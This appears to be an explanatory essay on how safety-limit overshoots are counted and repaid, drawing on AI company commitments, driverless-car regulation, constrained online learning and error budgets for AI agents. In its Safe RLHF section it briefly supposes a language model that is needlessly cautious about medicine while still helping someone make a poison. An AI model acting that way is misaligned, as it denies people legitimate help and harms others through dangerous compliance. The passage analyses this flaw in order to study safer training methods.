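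In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy openly and before it had to act on the promise. A promise it would have broken under pressure would have protected nobody, and regulators might have relied on it. But the change makes any new promise of later caution harder to believe. A company that had taken too much risk and was supposed to be extra cautious for several months would face the same competitors, and could give the same reason for not following through. This is a time-inconsistency problem involving competitors, because the disadvantage of keeping the promise grows with every month that they continue.

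Anthropic has since shown that it will sometimes slow down without a binding rule. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company would delay its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay in January. Nolan reports that Anthropic delayed training, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describe a delay to release. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors apparently didn't expect the delay to cost much.

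Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, so the delay wasn't meant to make up for an earlier overshoot. An outsider also couldn't have predicted the delay's timing or length from the company's written policy.

The law could make such promises more binding. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. Because companies write their own frameworks, one that promises to act "as appropriate" takes on much less legal risk than one that sets a numerical risk budget and promises to make up any overshoot, which is a definite commitment the state can enforce. The law therefore gives companies a reason not to set a numerical limit unless it also requires one.

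## Driverless cars: how regulators count incidents

AI developers have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but regulators of driverless cars can count real incidents. The same software drives a company's whole fleet, so one update can change how every car behaves. Regulators must then decide whether incidents from before the update still matter, a problem they don't face with human drivers.

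In the United States, the states decide who may run driverless cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, handles safety defects. The two hardest cases so far involved Cruise, which General Motors owned, and Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

### How Cruise lost its permits

On 17 August 2023 a Cruise robotaxi carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine in San Francisco. The next day the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. The cut was to last until the DMV finished investigating and Cruise took corrective action, so a few months without incidents would not have been enough to end it.

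Cruise updated its software to slow the cars when they detected a siren and to better predict what emergency vehicles would do, according to Government Fleet's *California DMV Removes Cruise's Driverless Vehicle Testing Permits* (2023). The next serious incident, on 2 October, was different. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car, which struck the pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged them about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

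The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October, partly on safety grounds and partly because Cruise had not disclosed full details of the collision, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*. Cruise replied that it had shared the material promptly, according to *Cruise Shuts Down Self-Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns*, but it stopped its robotaxis across the country. It could still test cars with a safety driver (Hull and Welch, 2023, *California suspends Cruise self-driving cars from operating in the state*). The DMV wrote that "there is no set time for a suspension" (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

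In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to update the software that controlled what they did after a collision. The update addressed the dragging, but software could not resolve the complaint about disclosure. Cruise resumed driving in 2024 with humans at the wheel, but never regained its permits for driverless service in California. That December, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition.

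### Waymo and the school buses

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until it finishes loading or unloading. In autumn 2025, cameras on Austin school buses kept recording Waymo cars that drove past.

Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a software release dated 20 August had changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could now wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on to get out of the way. The first known case came on 22 September. Engineers found the fault in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, before filing the recall on 10 December. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and said it had caused no collisions.

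The Austin Independent School District's letter to Waymo of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), lists 19 violations since the school year began, about 1.5 a week. At least seven of them are therefore not among the 12 citations that Waymo traced to the fault. In one case, a car drove past while a student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo had already refused a similar request at a meeting that month, a district police official told The Texas Tribune (2026).

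Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to assure it that updates were in place. They are weak evidence that the fix failed, because some cars didn't receive it until 17 November. The five that followed, which brought Austin's total to 24 by mid-January according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, are stronger evidence. They work out to about one per school week, leaving out holidays. If the old rate of 1.5 a week had continued, the chance of seeing so few would still have been about one in four, so the drop could easily have been luck. By early March the district had issued a total of 25 tickets. One more in seven weeks suggests a real improvement, unless Waymo cars were encountering far fewer school buses.

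At least one of the later violations had a cause that the November fix could not have addressed. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped correctly on 12 January and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

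In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier fix was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the school bus incidents it identified came after Waymo finished the software update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). But in Austin, at least 19 of the 25 incidents happened before Waymo finished the update or within three days of it. NHTSA's count is national and includes any incident Waymo knows about, ticketed or not. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the agency has kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many incidents came after the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

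The counts also don't show whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers. Austin mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations in total over roughly the period of the first 19 Waymo violations, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Comparing the two groups requires knowing how often each met a stopped bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its cars had done so.

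### What the rules count

California had no way to ticket a car without a driver until the DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Police can now send the company a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" for a moving violation. According to Particle News' *California Lets Police Ticket Driverless Cars, Clears Testing for Autonomous Trucks*, the notices began on 1 July, and companies must report each one to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 hours in serious cases. The DMV also collects data on crashes, hard braking, system failures and miles driven. It can limit a company's fleet size, speed and operating area, keep its cars off the road in bad weather, or suspend its permit.

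California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces no fixed budget. It gives no number of notices that triggers a restriction, no period over which notices count, and no provision for a software update to clear them. This lets officials treat a dangerous violation differently from a trivial one, but an operator can't tell how close it is to losing part of its fleet.

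Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the new rules don't change the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxi companies. Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) reports that, under another recent rule, California will penalise a company whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes. That limit applies to a single incident, so there is no running total to reset.

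Federal law requires a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, but it sets no minimum number of incidents. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation after a media report of a single incident. A standing federal order requires companies to report certain crashes. Waymo filed its report five days after one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026 (NHTSA, *PE26001 Open Resume*, 2026). Driving past a bus without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash, however often it happens, which is one reason the Austin cameras mattered.

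A software update completes the work required by a recall, but the earlier incidents stay on record. NHTSA asked Waymo for three years of school-bus incidents and the software version each car was running at the time. With that information, the agency can compare versions instead of adding up all the fleet's incidents.

The federal system is closer to a reset when a company's recalls involve different faults, because recall law doesn't treat a sixth recall more severely than a first. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026 after 13 incidents in construction zones, and kept them off highways until it could update them. This was Waymo's sixth recall, after others over flooded roads, school buses, gates and towed vehicles, according to *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* (Roads & Bridges).

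On 17 November 2026 the California DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban followed incidents in construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). It keeps the cars off the roads where the DMV sees the danger but lets them run elsewhere, so Waymo loses fewer trips than it would if the DMV halved its whole fleet.

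Austin had much weaker tools. Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017, so the school district could only write tickets. These cost Waymo about $450 a week (1.5 tickets at $300 each). The halt the district wanted would have taken Waymo's cars off the road for more than eight hours every school day. Waymo paid every ticket on time. The twenty-fifth ticket cost the same as the first, so Waymo had no extra reason to stop as the tickets added up.

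### The points system for human drivers

California handles human drivers with an explicit count. A typical moving violation or at-fault crash adds 1 point to a driver's record, and drunk driving or a hit-and-run adds 2. Under the state's Vehicle Code, the DMV presumes that a driver is negligent, and can suspend their licence, if they reach any one of three limits:

| Window | Points that trigger action | Most a driver can have without triggering it |
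|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 | 3 |
| 24 months | 6 | 5 |
| 36 months | 8 | 7 |

All three windows roll forward together. With only the 12-month limit, a driver could collect 3 points every year. The longer windows reduce this to 3 points in the first year, 2 in the second and 2 in the third. A bad first year leaves less room in the next two, as it would under carry-over, but the points eventually stop counting. The short window also catches someone who suddenly starts driving dangerously, long before they would reach 8 points.

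The same point limits wouldn't work for a fleet. A fleet that covers 50 million miles a year drives as far as about 4,000 people driving 12,500 miles each. A limit of four points a year would shut it down almost at once. Allowing four points for each of those 4,000 drivers would be too lenient, because the fleet could collect nearly 16,000 points, while hardly any human drivers come close to their limit. The Vehicle Code already requires the DMV to consider a driver's mileage at a hearing. A limit for fleets would have to start from violations per million miles.

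| System | What counts | Period | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers in California | Points | 12, 24 and 36 months | The suspension runs out |
| Driverless fleets in California | Violations, crashes and other signs of danger | None announced | The DMV decides that the company may resume |
| Federal recalls | Evidence of a particular defect | No fixed limit | An adequate fix |
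| School-bus tickets in Austin | Each violation | None | No restriction, only a fine |

### Repaying an overshoot and learning from it

A regulator can be stricter after an overshoot either to make the operator offset the excess or because it has learned that the system is more dangerous than it thought. The DMV restricted Cruise for the second reason, because the restrictions depended on an investigation and corrective action, and nobody calculated how many days without incidents would offset a collision.

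Take the city that allows its delivery robots 10 incidents a quarter and sees 16. Suppose it had thought the robots' true average was equally likely to be 10 or 16. If incidents are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of this kind. The chance of exactly 16 incidents is 9.9% if the average is 16 and 2.2% if it is 10. The probability that the higher average is the true one therefore rises from 50% to

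9.9 / (9.9 + 2.2) ≈ 82%

The city should now expect about 15 incidents next quarter if nothing changes. Even if it forgives all 6 extra incidents, it has to restrict the fleet to get back to 10. The table shows how much of the fleet could run next quarter, assuming incidents are proportional to the number of robots.

| What the city believes | It forgives the 6 (allowance of 10) | It deducts the 6 (allowance of 4) |
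|---|---|---|
| The true average is 10 | 100% | 40% |
| There is an 82% chance that it is 16 | 67% | 27% |

A third of the fleet has to stop because the cars now look more dangerous. The further cut, from 67% of the fleet to 27%, makes up for past overshoots and needs its own justification, such as a yearly limit that matters in itself. If a city deducts overshoots because they suggest danger, and also cuts the fleet because it looks dangerous, it counts the same evidence against the operator twice.

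The two reasons can even conflict. If the robots had 12 incidents, a carry-over rule would deduct 2 because the operator went over its budget. But 12 incidents are slightly more likely if the average is 10 than if it is 16, so the probability of the higher average falls from 50% to 41%, which gives the city a small reason to trust the robots more.

Repayment and caution based on learning also end at different times. An operator finishes repaying when its balance reaches zero, even if its cars are as dangerous as before. Caution based on learning should last until new evidence changes the city's view of the danger, which might take a week or several years.

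Longer windows help regulators tell more dangerous fleets from safer ones, as well as helping with repayment. Suppose the city steps in whenever a quarter brings 16 or more incidents. Over a year, it would catch a fleet with a true quarterly average of 16 about 95% of the time, but it would also step in against 18% of fleets that average 10. If it instead waited for 51 incidents in a year, it would catch the fleet averaging 16 about 96% of the time and wrongly restrict only 5% of those averaging 10. However, the city would act later, because a fleet averaging 16 a quarter takes more than nine months to reach 51. The city could use both limits, with a high quarterly one for sudden failures and a yearly one for fleets that are consistently slightly too dangerous.

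### When a fix makes old incidents irrelevant

A regulator concerned only with future danger can ignore old incidents if it knows that an update removed their cause and changed nothing else. In practice, it has to judge how likely the fix is to work.

Suppose the robots' operator installs an update after the 16 incidents, and the city thinks the update has a 70% chance of lowering an average of 16 to 10. The probability that the average is still 16 drops from 82% to about 25%. The city would expect 11.5 incidents next quarter and could let 87% of the fleet run instead of 67%. Another 16 incidents would raise the probability that the average is still 16 to 60%, and the city would have good reason to trust the operator's next update less.

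The school-bus case shows why 100% would be too generous. Waymo found a specific fault and explained how its update removed it, but the remote worker's mistake in January led to the same violation. An incident stops being informative only when the fix addresses its cause, so a regulator has to sort old incidents by cause before deciding which to discard.

Updates can also make a good record irrelevant. Waymo traced its fault to the August release, so thousands of safe encounters under earlier versions did not show what the cars would do in September. An operator that wants old violations struck off after an update should not keep full credit for the good months before it. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that is right,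 it is an average over all kinds of driving, and a fault that appears only beside school buses would barely affect it.

Regulators may still learn something about a company from its old incidents. Waymo had updated its whole fleet eight weeks after the first known case, which counts in its favour, but twelve days before every car had the updates, it assured the district that they were in place. Doubts about Cruise's disclosure remained after the fault was gone, because the DMV depends on companies to tell it what their cars have done.

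A regulator should wait longer for proof when the incidents were rarer to begin with. At Austin's old rate of 1.5 a week, there would have been only a 5% chance of two school weeks without a violation if the fix had done nothing. Deaths are much rarer, at a little over one per 100 million miles on American roads, so a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without one before a regulator could be 95% confident that its death rate was lower.

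Parking the fleet would offset an overshoot quickly, but it wouldn't show whether the fix works. Cars with safety drivers can test the fix around school buses with less risk than driverless cars. When the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, it still let the company test with safety drivers.

In California, a human driver with a minor violation can usually attend traffic school, and the DMV then keeps the point off the record that insurers see. A driver can do this only once every 18 months. A regulator could similarly clear a driverless-car operator's incidents once a tested software update fixes their cause, but refuse to clear new ones if the same violation returns within a year or two.

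## Safety limits in machine learning: can safe steps offset unsafe ones?

When an AI system is trained under a safety limit, the learner (the program in training) makes a choice at each step, which earns a reward and incurs a safety cost. Its task is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the safety cost at or below the limit. It often learns a choice's safety cost only after making it, so it will sometimes exceed the limit. Researchers can count these overshoots in two main ways.

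Suppose the limit is 1 and the costs over five steps are 4, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The signed score adds up every difference from the limit, above or below:

3 + 0 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 0

The excess score adds up only the amounts above the limit:

3 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 3

The learner has kept to the limit under the signed score, because three safe steps cancelled one unsafe step. It went over by 3 under the excess score, and later safe steps cannot reduce that figure.

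The signed score caught on partly because making every choice obey a complicated limit exactly can take a lot of computation. In 2012, Mehrdad Mahdavi and colleagues avoided this by letting the learner exceed the limit on some steps as long as the total stayed within it over the long run. Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, objected that very safe steps could then cancel out violations. They proposed adding up the square of each excess instead, so that safe steps no longer offset violations and one large excess counts for more than several small ones with the same total.

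As a compromise, *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) measures the largest total overspend in any run of consecutive steps. Safe steps can offset unsafe ones within the run, but the run can start anywhere, so early savings can't offset a later overspend.

| Costs, with a limit of 1 | Signed score | Largest overspend in any run | Excess score | Squared excesses |
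|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0, 2, repeated 50 times | 0 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

The signed score is 0 whether the expensive step comes first or last, so it allows banking as well as makeup.

### The running debt

Neely (2014), in *A Simple Convergence Time Analysis of Drift-Plus-Penalty for Stochastic Optimization*, describes the standard way to make a learner repay its excesses. The learner keeps a running debt and updates it after each step:

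new debt = max(0, debt + cost − limit)

In the example, the first step has a cost of 4 and raises the debt from 0 to 3. The second step's cost equals the limit, so the debt stays at 3. The next three steps have zero cost, and each lowers the debt by 1, bringing it to 0. A sixth zero-cost step would leave it at 0, because the debt cannot go negative. The running debt is therefore carry-over without banking, and its highest value always equals Aggarwal's score.

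The debt also sets how much the learner cares about cost. At each step, it picks the option with the highest value of

V × reward − debt × cost

where V is a fixed number that sets the importance of reward. Suppose a delivery robot can drive fast, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, or slowly, for a reward of 5 and no cost. Let V be 1. With no debt, driving fast is worth 10 and driving slowly 5, so the robot drives fast and its debt rises to 3. Driving fast is now worth 10 − 12 = −2, so it drives slowly until the debt has fallen to 1. Then driving fast is worth 6, and it speeds up again.

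The robot soon settles into driving fast on every fourth step. Its average cost is exactly 1 and its average reward is 6.25, compared with 5 if it had to obey the limit at every step. After 1,000 steps, the running debt has kept the robot's signed score down to 4 but has hardly limited its excess score, which is 753.

A larger V makes the learner slower to react. If V is 10, the robot drives fast five times in a row and reaches a debt of 15 before it first slows down. Neely proves that, in general, getting ten times closer to the best possible performance may require a debt about ten times as large and a hundred times as many steps before the averages settle.

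The debt never rules out an action. Even with a debt of 4, the robot in the first version would drive fast for an urgent delivery with a reward of 30, since 30 − 16 is still more than 5. A budget enforced on a deployed agent, however, can block the action outright.

To offset an overshoot, a learner also needs later steps at which it can stay below the limit. *Online Convex Optimization with Time-Varying Constraints* (Neely and Yu, 2017) recounts an example in which rewards and constraints change over time, and any learner that does nearly as well as possible through step T makes choices that lead to large violations by step 2T. Most later work avoids this problem by assuming that at least one choice meets the limit at every step, and by comparing the learner only with such choices.

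### What a stricter score costs

Researchers measure lost performance by regret, which is how much worse the learner does in total than the best single choice that always meets the limit, a choice that can only be identified in hindsight. A good method keeps regret to about √T after T steps, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Likewise, if the excess score grows more slowly than T, the average excess per step shrinks towards zero, although the total may keep growing.

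Yuan and Lamperski's method keeps both regret and the sum of squared excesses to about √T. The plain excess score can grow as fast as T^(3/4), the same rate Mahdavi's method had achieved for the signed score, so the stricter count did not worsen the growth rate. Under some extra conditions, no single excess is larger than about T^(−1/6), or 0.1 after a million steps. In a small simulation, the older method swung back and forth across the limit, while theirs stayed close to it.

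Their method also has a setting that trades performance for safety. Over a million steps, one value of this setting reduces the excess score from about 31,600 to 10,000 but raises regret from 1,000 to 10,000. Yi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization*, then found a method that reduces the excess score to about T^(1/4) while keeping regret at √T, though it has to solve a harder optimisation problem at each step.

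These results apply to a fixed limit. Violations are harder to avoid when the limit changes and the learner sees each change only after choosing. In 2024 Abhishek Sinha and Rahul Vaze achieved an excess score of about √T × log T with regret of √T. Many researchers believed that, except in the simplest problems, nobody could get the excess score below √T without giving up performance.

*Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) disproved this for problems where the learner adjusts two quantities, such as speed and distance from the kerb. The paper analyses a method that takes a step to improve performance, then moves to the nearest choice that meets every limit so far. Each violation means a new limit has cut a piece off the set of permitted choices, reducing either its area or its perimeter. Since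 both started out finite, the violations can add up to only about T^(1/3).

They guessed that the true total might not grow at all. Four months later, *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (2026), by the same three researchers, showed that it can grow as fast as T^(1/4) with two quantities and nearly as fast as √T with many.

Some guarantees also become almost meaningless when there are many quantities to adjust, because the number multiplying √T can be enormous. With ten quantities, an earlier analysis gave a factor on the order of 100,000. *Nested Convex-Body Chasing for Online Optimization with Evolving Feasible Sets* (Sarkar and Chakrabartty, 2026) reduces it to about 5.

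The table compares these guarantees after a million steps. It leaves out constant factors, so it shows how the totals grow but doesn't predict a real system's totals.

| Setting | Regret | Excess score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit, 2018 method | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| Fixed limit, 2018 method set for more safety | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fixed limit, 2021 method | 1,000 | 32 |
| Fixed limit, with a known safe choice (2025) | 1,000 | 0 |
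| Changing limit, 2024 method | 1,000 | 13,800 |
| Changing limit, best general result in 2026 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Changing limit, two quantities (2026) | 1,000 | 100 |

*Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps* (Hutchinson and Alizadeh, 2025) presents a method that can avoid violating the limit at all. After each step to improve performance, the method takes a second step back towards the safe region, aiming slightly inside the limit to leave a margin for error. Regret still grows as √T. To avoid all violations, the learner must be given at the start one choice that is safe with room to spare. Without it, the learner may exceed the limit at first, but only for a number of steps proportional to log T.

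### Correcting an excess without repaying it

A simple way to stop safe steps from offsetting unsafe ones is to add only the excesses to the running debt, as *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) does. The debt then never shrinks, so the limit works like a lifetime risk allowance that never refills.

Many of the best guarantees for the running debt assume that some choice stays below the limit by a definite margin, so the learner can always use it to reduce the debt. The usual proof fails once every safe step counts as zero, because a choice well below the limit then reduces the debt no more than one exactly at it. In *Distributed Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2023) made the margin usable again by changing how the penalty is set. With regret at √T, this lowered their bound on the excess score from T^(3/4)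 to √T.

Yuan and Lamperski's method does not accumulate debt from past overshoots. Its penalty at each step is proportional to how far the current choice exceeds the limit, and disappears as soon as the learner is back within it. The next table shows the results of all three rules on the original costs.

| Step | Cost | Running debt | Debt that adds only excesses | Penalty based on the current excess |
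|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The method designed to stop safe steps from cancelling unsafe ones has the shortest memory because extra caution later can't lower the excess score. There is therefore no reason to demand that caution as repayment, and the learner only has to find the limit and stay within it. Hutchinson and Alizadeh's method doesn't keep a debt either. The one Balasundaram and colleagues studied records which choices past limits have ruled out, but not by how much it broke those limits. The California DMV took a similar approach when it tied the end of Cruise's restrictions to corrective action.

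Keeping a record of past overshoots can still help a learner work out how strict to be. If the current penalty fails to keep it within the limit, the accumulated excess raises the penalty until it does. The 2021 method of Yi and colleagues accumulates excesses in this way and has a much lower excess score than the 2018 method, which does not.

### When the learner can't measure its costs exactly

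The stricter score can seriously overstate violations when measurements are noisy. Suppose a learner's true cost is exactly at the limit at every step, but its readings vary around that cost with a standard deviation of 1. The errors cancel in the signed score. If the learner adds up only the amounts above the limit, it records an average excess of about 0.4 per step, although its true cost never exceeds the limit. The city would penalize the delivery fleet for chance variation in the same way if it deducted overshoots without crediting good quarters.

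Better statistics can't always solve this. Aggarwal compares two situations that produce identical readings. In one, the true cost is steady and the meter is off by half a unit, up or down at random. In the other, the meter is exact and the cost itself jumps up or down by half a unit. The learner should go right up to the limit in the first situation but stay half a unit below it in the second. Because the readings are identical, it must either lose performance in the first or break the limit about half the time in the second. Aggarwal proves that when the noise pattern is unknown to the learner, either regret or the excess score must grow in proportion to the number of steps.

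Giving the learner the pattern of the errors helps only a little. Even when the errors follow a bell curve of known width, it can't keep both regret and the excess score close to √T. Aggarwal's own method isn't given the pattern, but it keeps regret to about √T and the largest overspend in any run to only slightly more.

This is a practical argument for limiting a total when individual readings are unreliable, but it applies only if the errors average to zero. A meter that always reads half a unit low would let the learner go over budget by half a unit at every step without this showing up in the signed score.

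### Limits on whole episodes

In reinforcement learning, a system learns through repeated attempts called episodes, such as a delivery run or a game. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose what to do in each situation. The usual safety limit applies to a policy's average total cost per episode, which already lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones. For example, a policy with a total cost of 0 in 99 episodes and 100 in one episode has an average cost of 1, so it meets a limit of 1.

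The policy also changes during training, and *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) uses both scores to add up violations across the successive policies. Only the signed score lets a learner offset large early violations by following very safe policies late in training. However, both scores start from each policy's average cost, so the policy with one disastrous episode in 100 scores zero on either.

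The paper's algorithm also meets the stricter guarantee only under favourable conditions. When rewards and costs follow a fixed random pattern, regret and both scores grow more slowly than the number of episodes. When an opponent can change rewards and costs at will, the paper guarantees this slower growth for the signed score but not the stricter one, and it measures regret against only a fraction of the best possible reward.

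The most common methods use a penalty that works much like the running debt. Until recently, all their known guarantees allowed error cancellation, in which safe policies offset unsafe ones. A guarantee that covers only the average of the policies tried is a poor one for a robot learning on real streets, because individual policies could still be dangerous. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), Adrian Müller and colleagues gave the first proof that a method of this type could keep both regret and excesses growing more slowly than the number of episodes, even when safe episodes cannot offset unsafe ones.

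Another approach limits the cost of every episode instead of the average across episodes. In 2022 Aivar Sootla and colleagues proposed Sauté RL, which adds the remaining safety budget to what the agent observes. The agent starts each episode with a full budget, and each step's cost reduces it. Once the budget runs out, the agent receives a large penalty in place of its normal reward.

A robot might reach a busy crossing with either 5 units or half a unit of its budget left. It can learn to cross in the first case and wait in the second only if it observes its remaining budget as well as the crossing. The limit then applies to each episode, including the rare bad ones that an average can hide. But the budget resets at the start of each episode, so a robot that exceeds it in one episode starts the next with the full amount.

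### Safety limits in language model training

The best-known method for training a language model under an explicit safety limit, Safe RLHF, published by Josef Dai and colleagues in 2023, limits the model's average harm score. People judge the model's answers separately for helpfulness and harm. The researchers use these judgments to train one model that scores helpfulness and another that scores harm, giving harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. They then train the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below the limit, using a penalty that rises while the average is too high.

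Negative costs make it easy for harmless answers to offset harmful ones. If the limit is 0, nine harmless answers with a cost of −1 each can offset one harmful answer with a cost of 9. The model could meet the limit by being needlessly cautious about medicine while still helping someone who asks how to make a poison.

In 2024 Xiyue Peng and colleagues named this problem "safety compensation". Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization, applies the limit to each prompt and penalises only the excesses, so a safe answer to one prompt can't offset an unsafe answer to another. This applies the excess score across prompts instead of steps. Both rules still rely on the cost model, so neither will penalise a harmful answer that the model wrongly rates as harmless.

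### Which costs average out

Letting safe steps offset unsafe ones is reasonable when the harm depends only on the total and something can absorb the excess in the meantime. Aggarwal gives the example of a battery that starts full and recharges whenever a system uses less than its energy allowance. The battery never runs out as long as its capacity is at least the largest total excess use over any stretch of consecutive steps. A robot that uses 4, 1, 0, 0 and 0 units in successive steps, with an allowance of 1 per step, therefore needs a battery of 3 units. A company can similarly cover overspending with credit and repay it from later savings. Neely's main example is a wireless transmitter that must, on average, send data as fast as it arrives. The transmitter can let data wait while the signal is poor and catch up when the signal is good, because the same power then sends more.

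For the robot that chose between driving fast and slowly, the right rule depends on what the limit covers. If it covers battery charge, the robot should be free to average its use across steps, since a limit on every step would reduce its reward by a fifth without preventing any harm. If it covers the force with which the robot bumps into people, and anything above 1 causes injury, the limit should apply to every step even though the robot loses that fifth, because driving slowly on the next three steps doesn't undo an injury.

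The excess score isn't ideal for injuries either. It treats thirty bumps of 1.1 as equal to one of 4, though the light bumps might cause bruises and the hard one a broken leg. Squaring the excesses makes the hard bump count 30 times as much as all the light ones together. When the harm from a single excess would be irreversible, even the squared score only records a failure, and the learner needs a guarantee that it will never exceed the limit. According to Hutchinson and Alizadeh's results, a learner can have that guarantee without losing much performance if it starts from a choice that people already know to be safe.

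Some limits combine averaging with a ceiling. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends that radiation workers receive no more than 20 millisieverts a year on average over five years, and no more than 50 in any one year. A worker who receives 50 in the first year can receive only 50 more over the next four, and a worker who receives nothing for four years is still limited to 50 in the fifth.

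## Error budgets for AI agents

An operator can count how many tasks a deployed AI agent fails. The usual way to limit these failures is an error budget, a practice from site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping online services running. With a success target of 99.5%, an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a month may fail 50 of them. In ordinary software, a team that uses up its error budget stops releasing new features until the service is reliable again.

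### Google's example policy

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), in Google's handbook, is written for a fictional online game. If the game exceeds its error budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases except security fixes and repairs for the most urgent problems. The freeze ends when the game is back within its target.

In the meantime, the team must work on reliability if its own bug or procedural mistake used up the budget. It may carry on building features if the cause was, for example, a company-wide network failure or a load test. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the four-week budget requires a written review and at least one top-priority fix, even if total errors stay within the budget.

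Thurgood writes that the policy is not meant as a punishment. Changes cause roughly 70% of outages, so halting them should prevent some further failures.

The size of the overshoot has little effect on the length of the freeze. Suppose the game receives 1 million requests every four weeks, so a 99.9% target allows 1,000 errors. An outage causes 1,500 errors one Tuesday, and nothing else goes wrong. The freeze lasts four weeks, until that Tuesday drops out of the window, even if the team fixes the fault the same afternoon. It would also last four weeks if the outage had caused 15,000 errors. Under full carry-over, the team could have at most 500 errors in the four weeks after the smaller outage, and none for 56 weeks after the larger one.

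Errors that build up gradually clear sooner. If the game had 50 errors a day for four weeks and then none, it would be back within its target after eight days.

Google's practice is more flexible than the sample policy. Google Cloud describes a policy under which engineers block releases when the 30-day budget has run out and nobody has found the root cause. The restriction depends on what the team has learned, as with California's restrictions on Cruise. Google Cloud (2018) also calls a freeze a last resort and suggests first agreeing to move some work from features to reliability.

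If the people in charge don't all want to apply their error budget policy after an overshoot, Google advises them to renegotiate it. That is sensible when the target was wrong, but it can also tempt them to relent, as escape clauses do in price-level targeting.

### Calendar months and rolling windows

A calendar month is convenient for planning, but Google points out that users still remember an outage from the 31st after a new month begins. It recommends a rolling four-week window, which always contains the same number of weekends.

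The difference matters more for agents, which can make many mistakes in a few minutes. Suppose an agent is allowed 10 failures a month. It fails 10 times just before midnight on 31 January and 10 more times just after. The table shows how many failures count against the limit under three rules, in a year without a leap day.

| Date | Calendar month | Last 30 days | Total that never expires |
|---|---|---|---|
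| 31 January | 10 | 10 | 10 |
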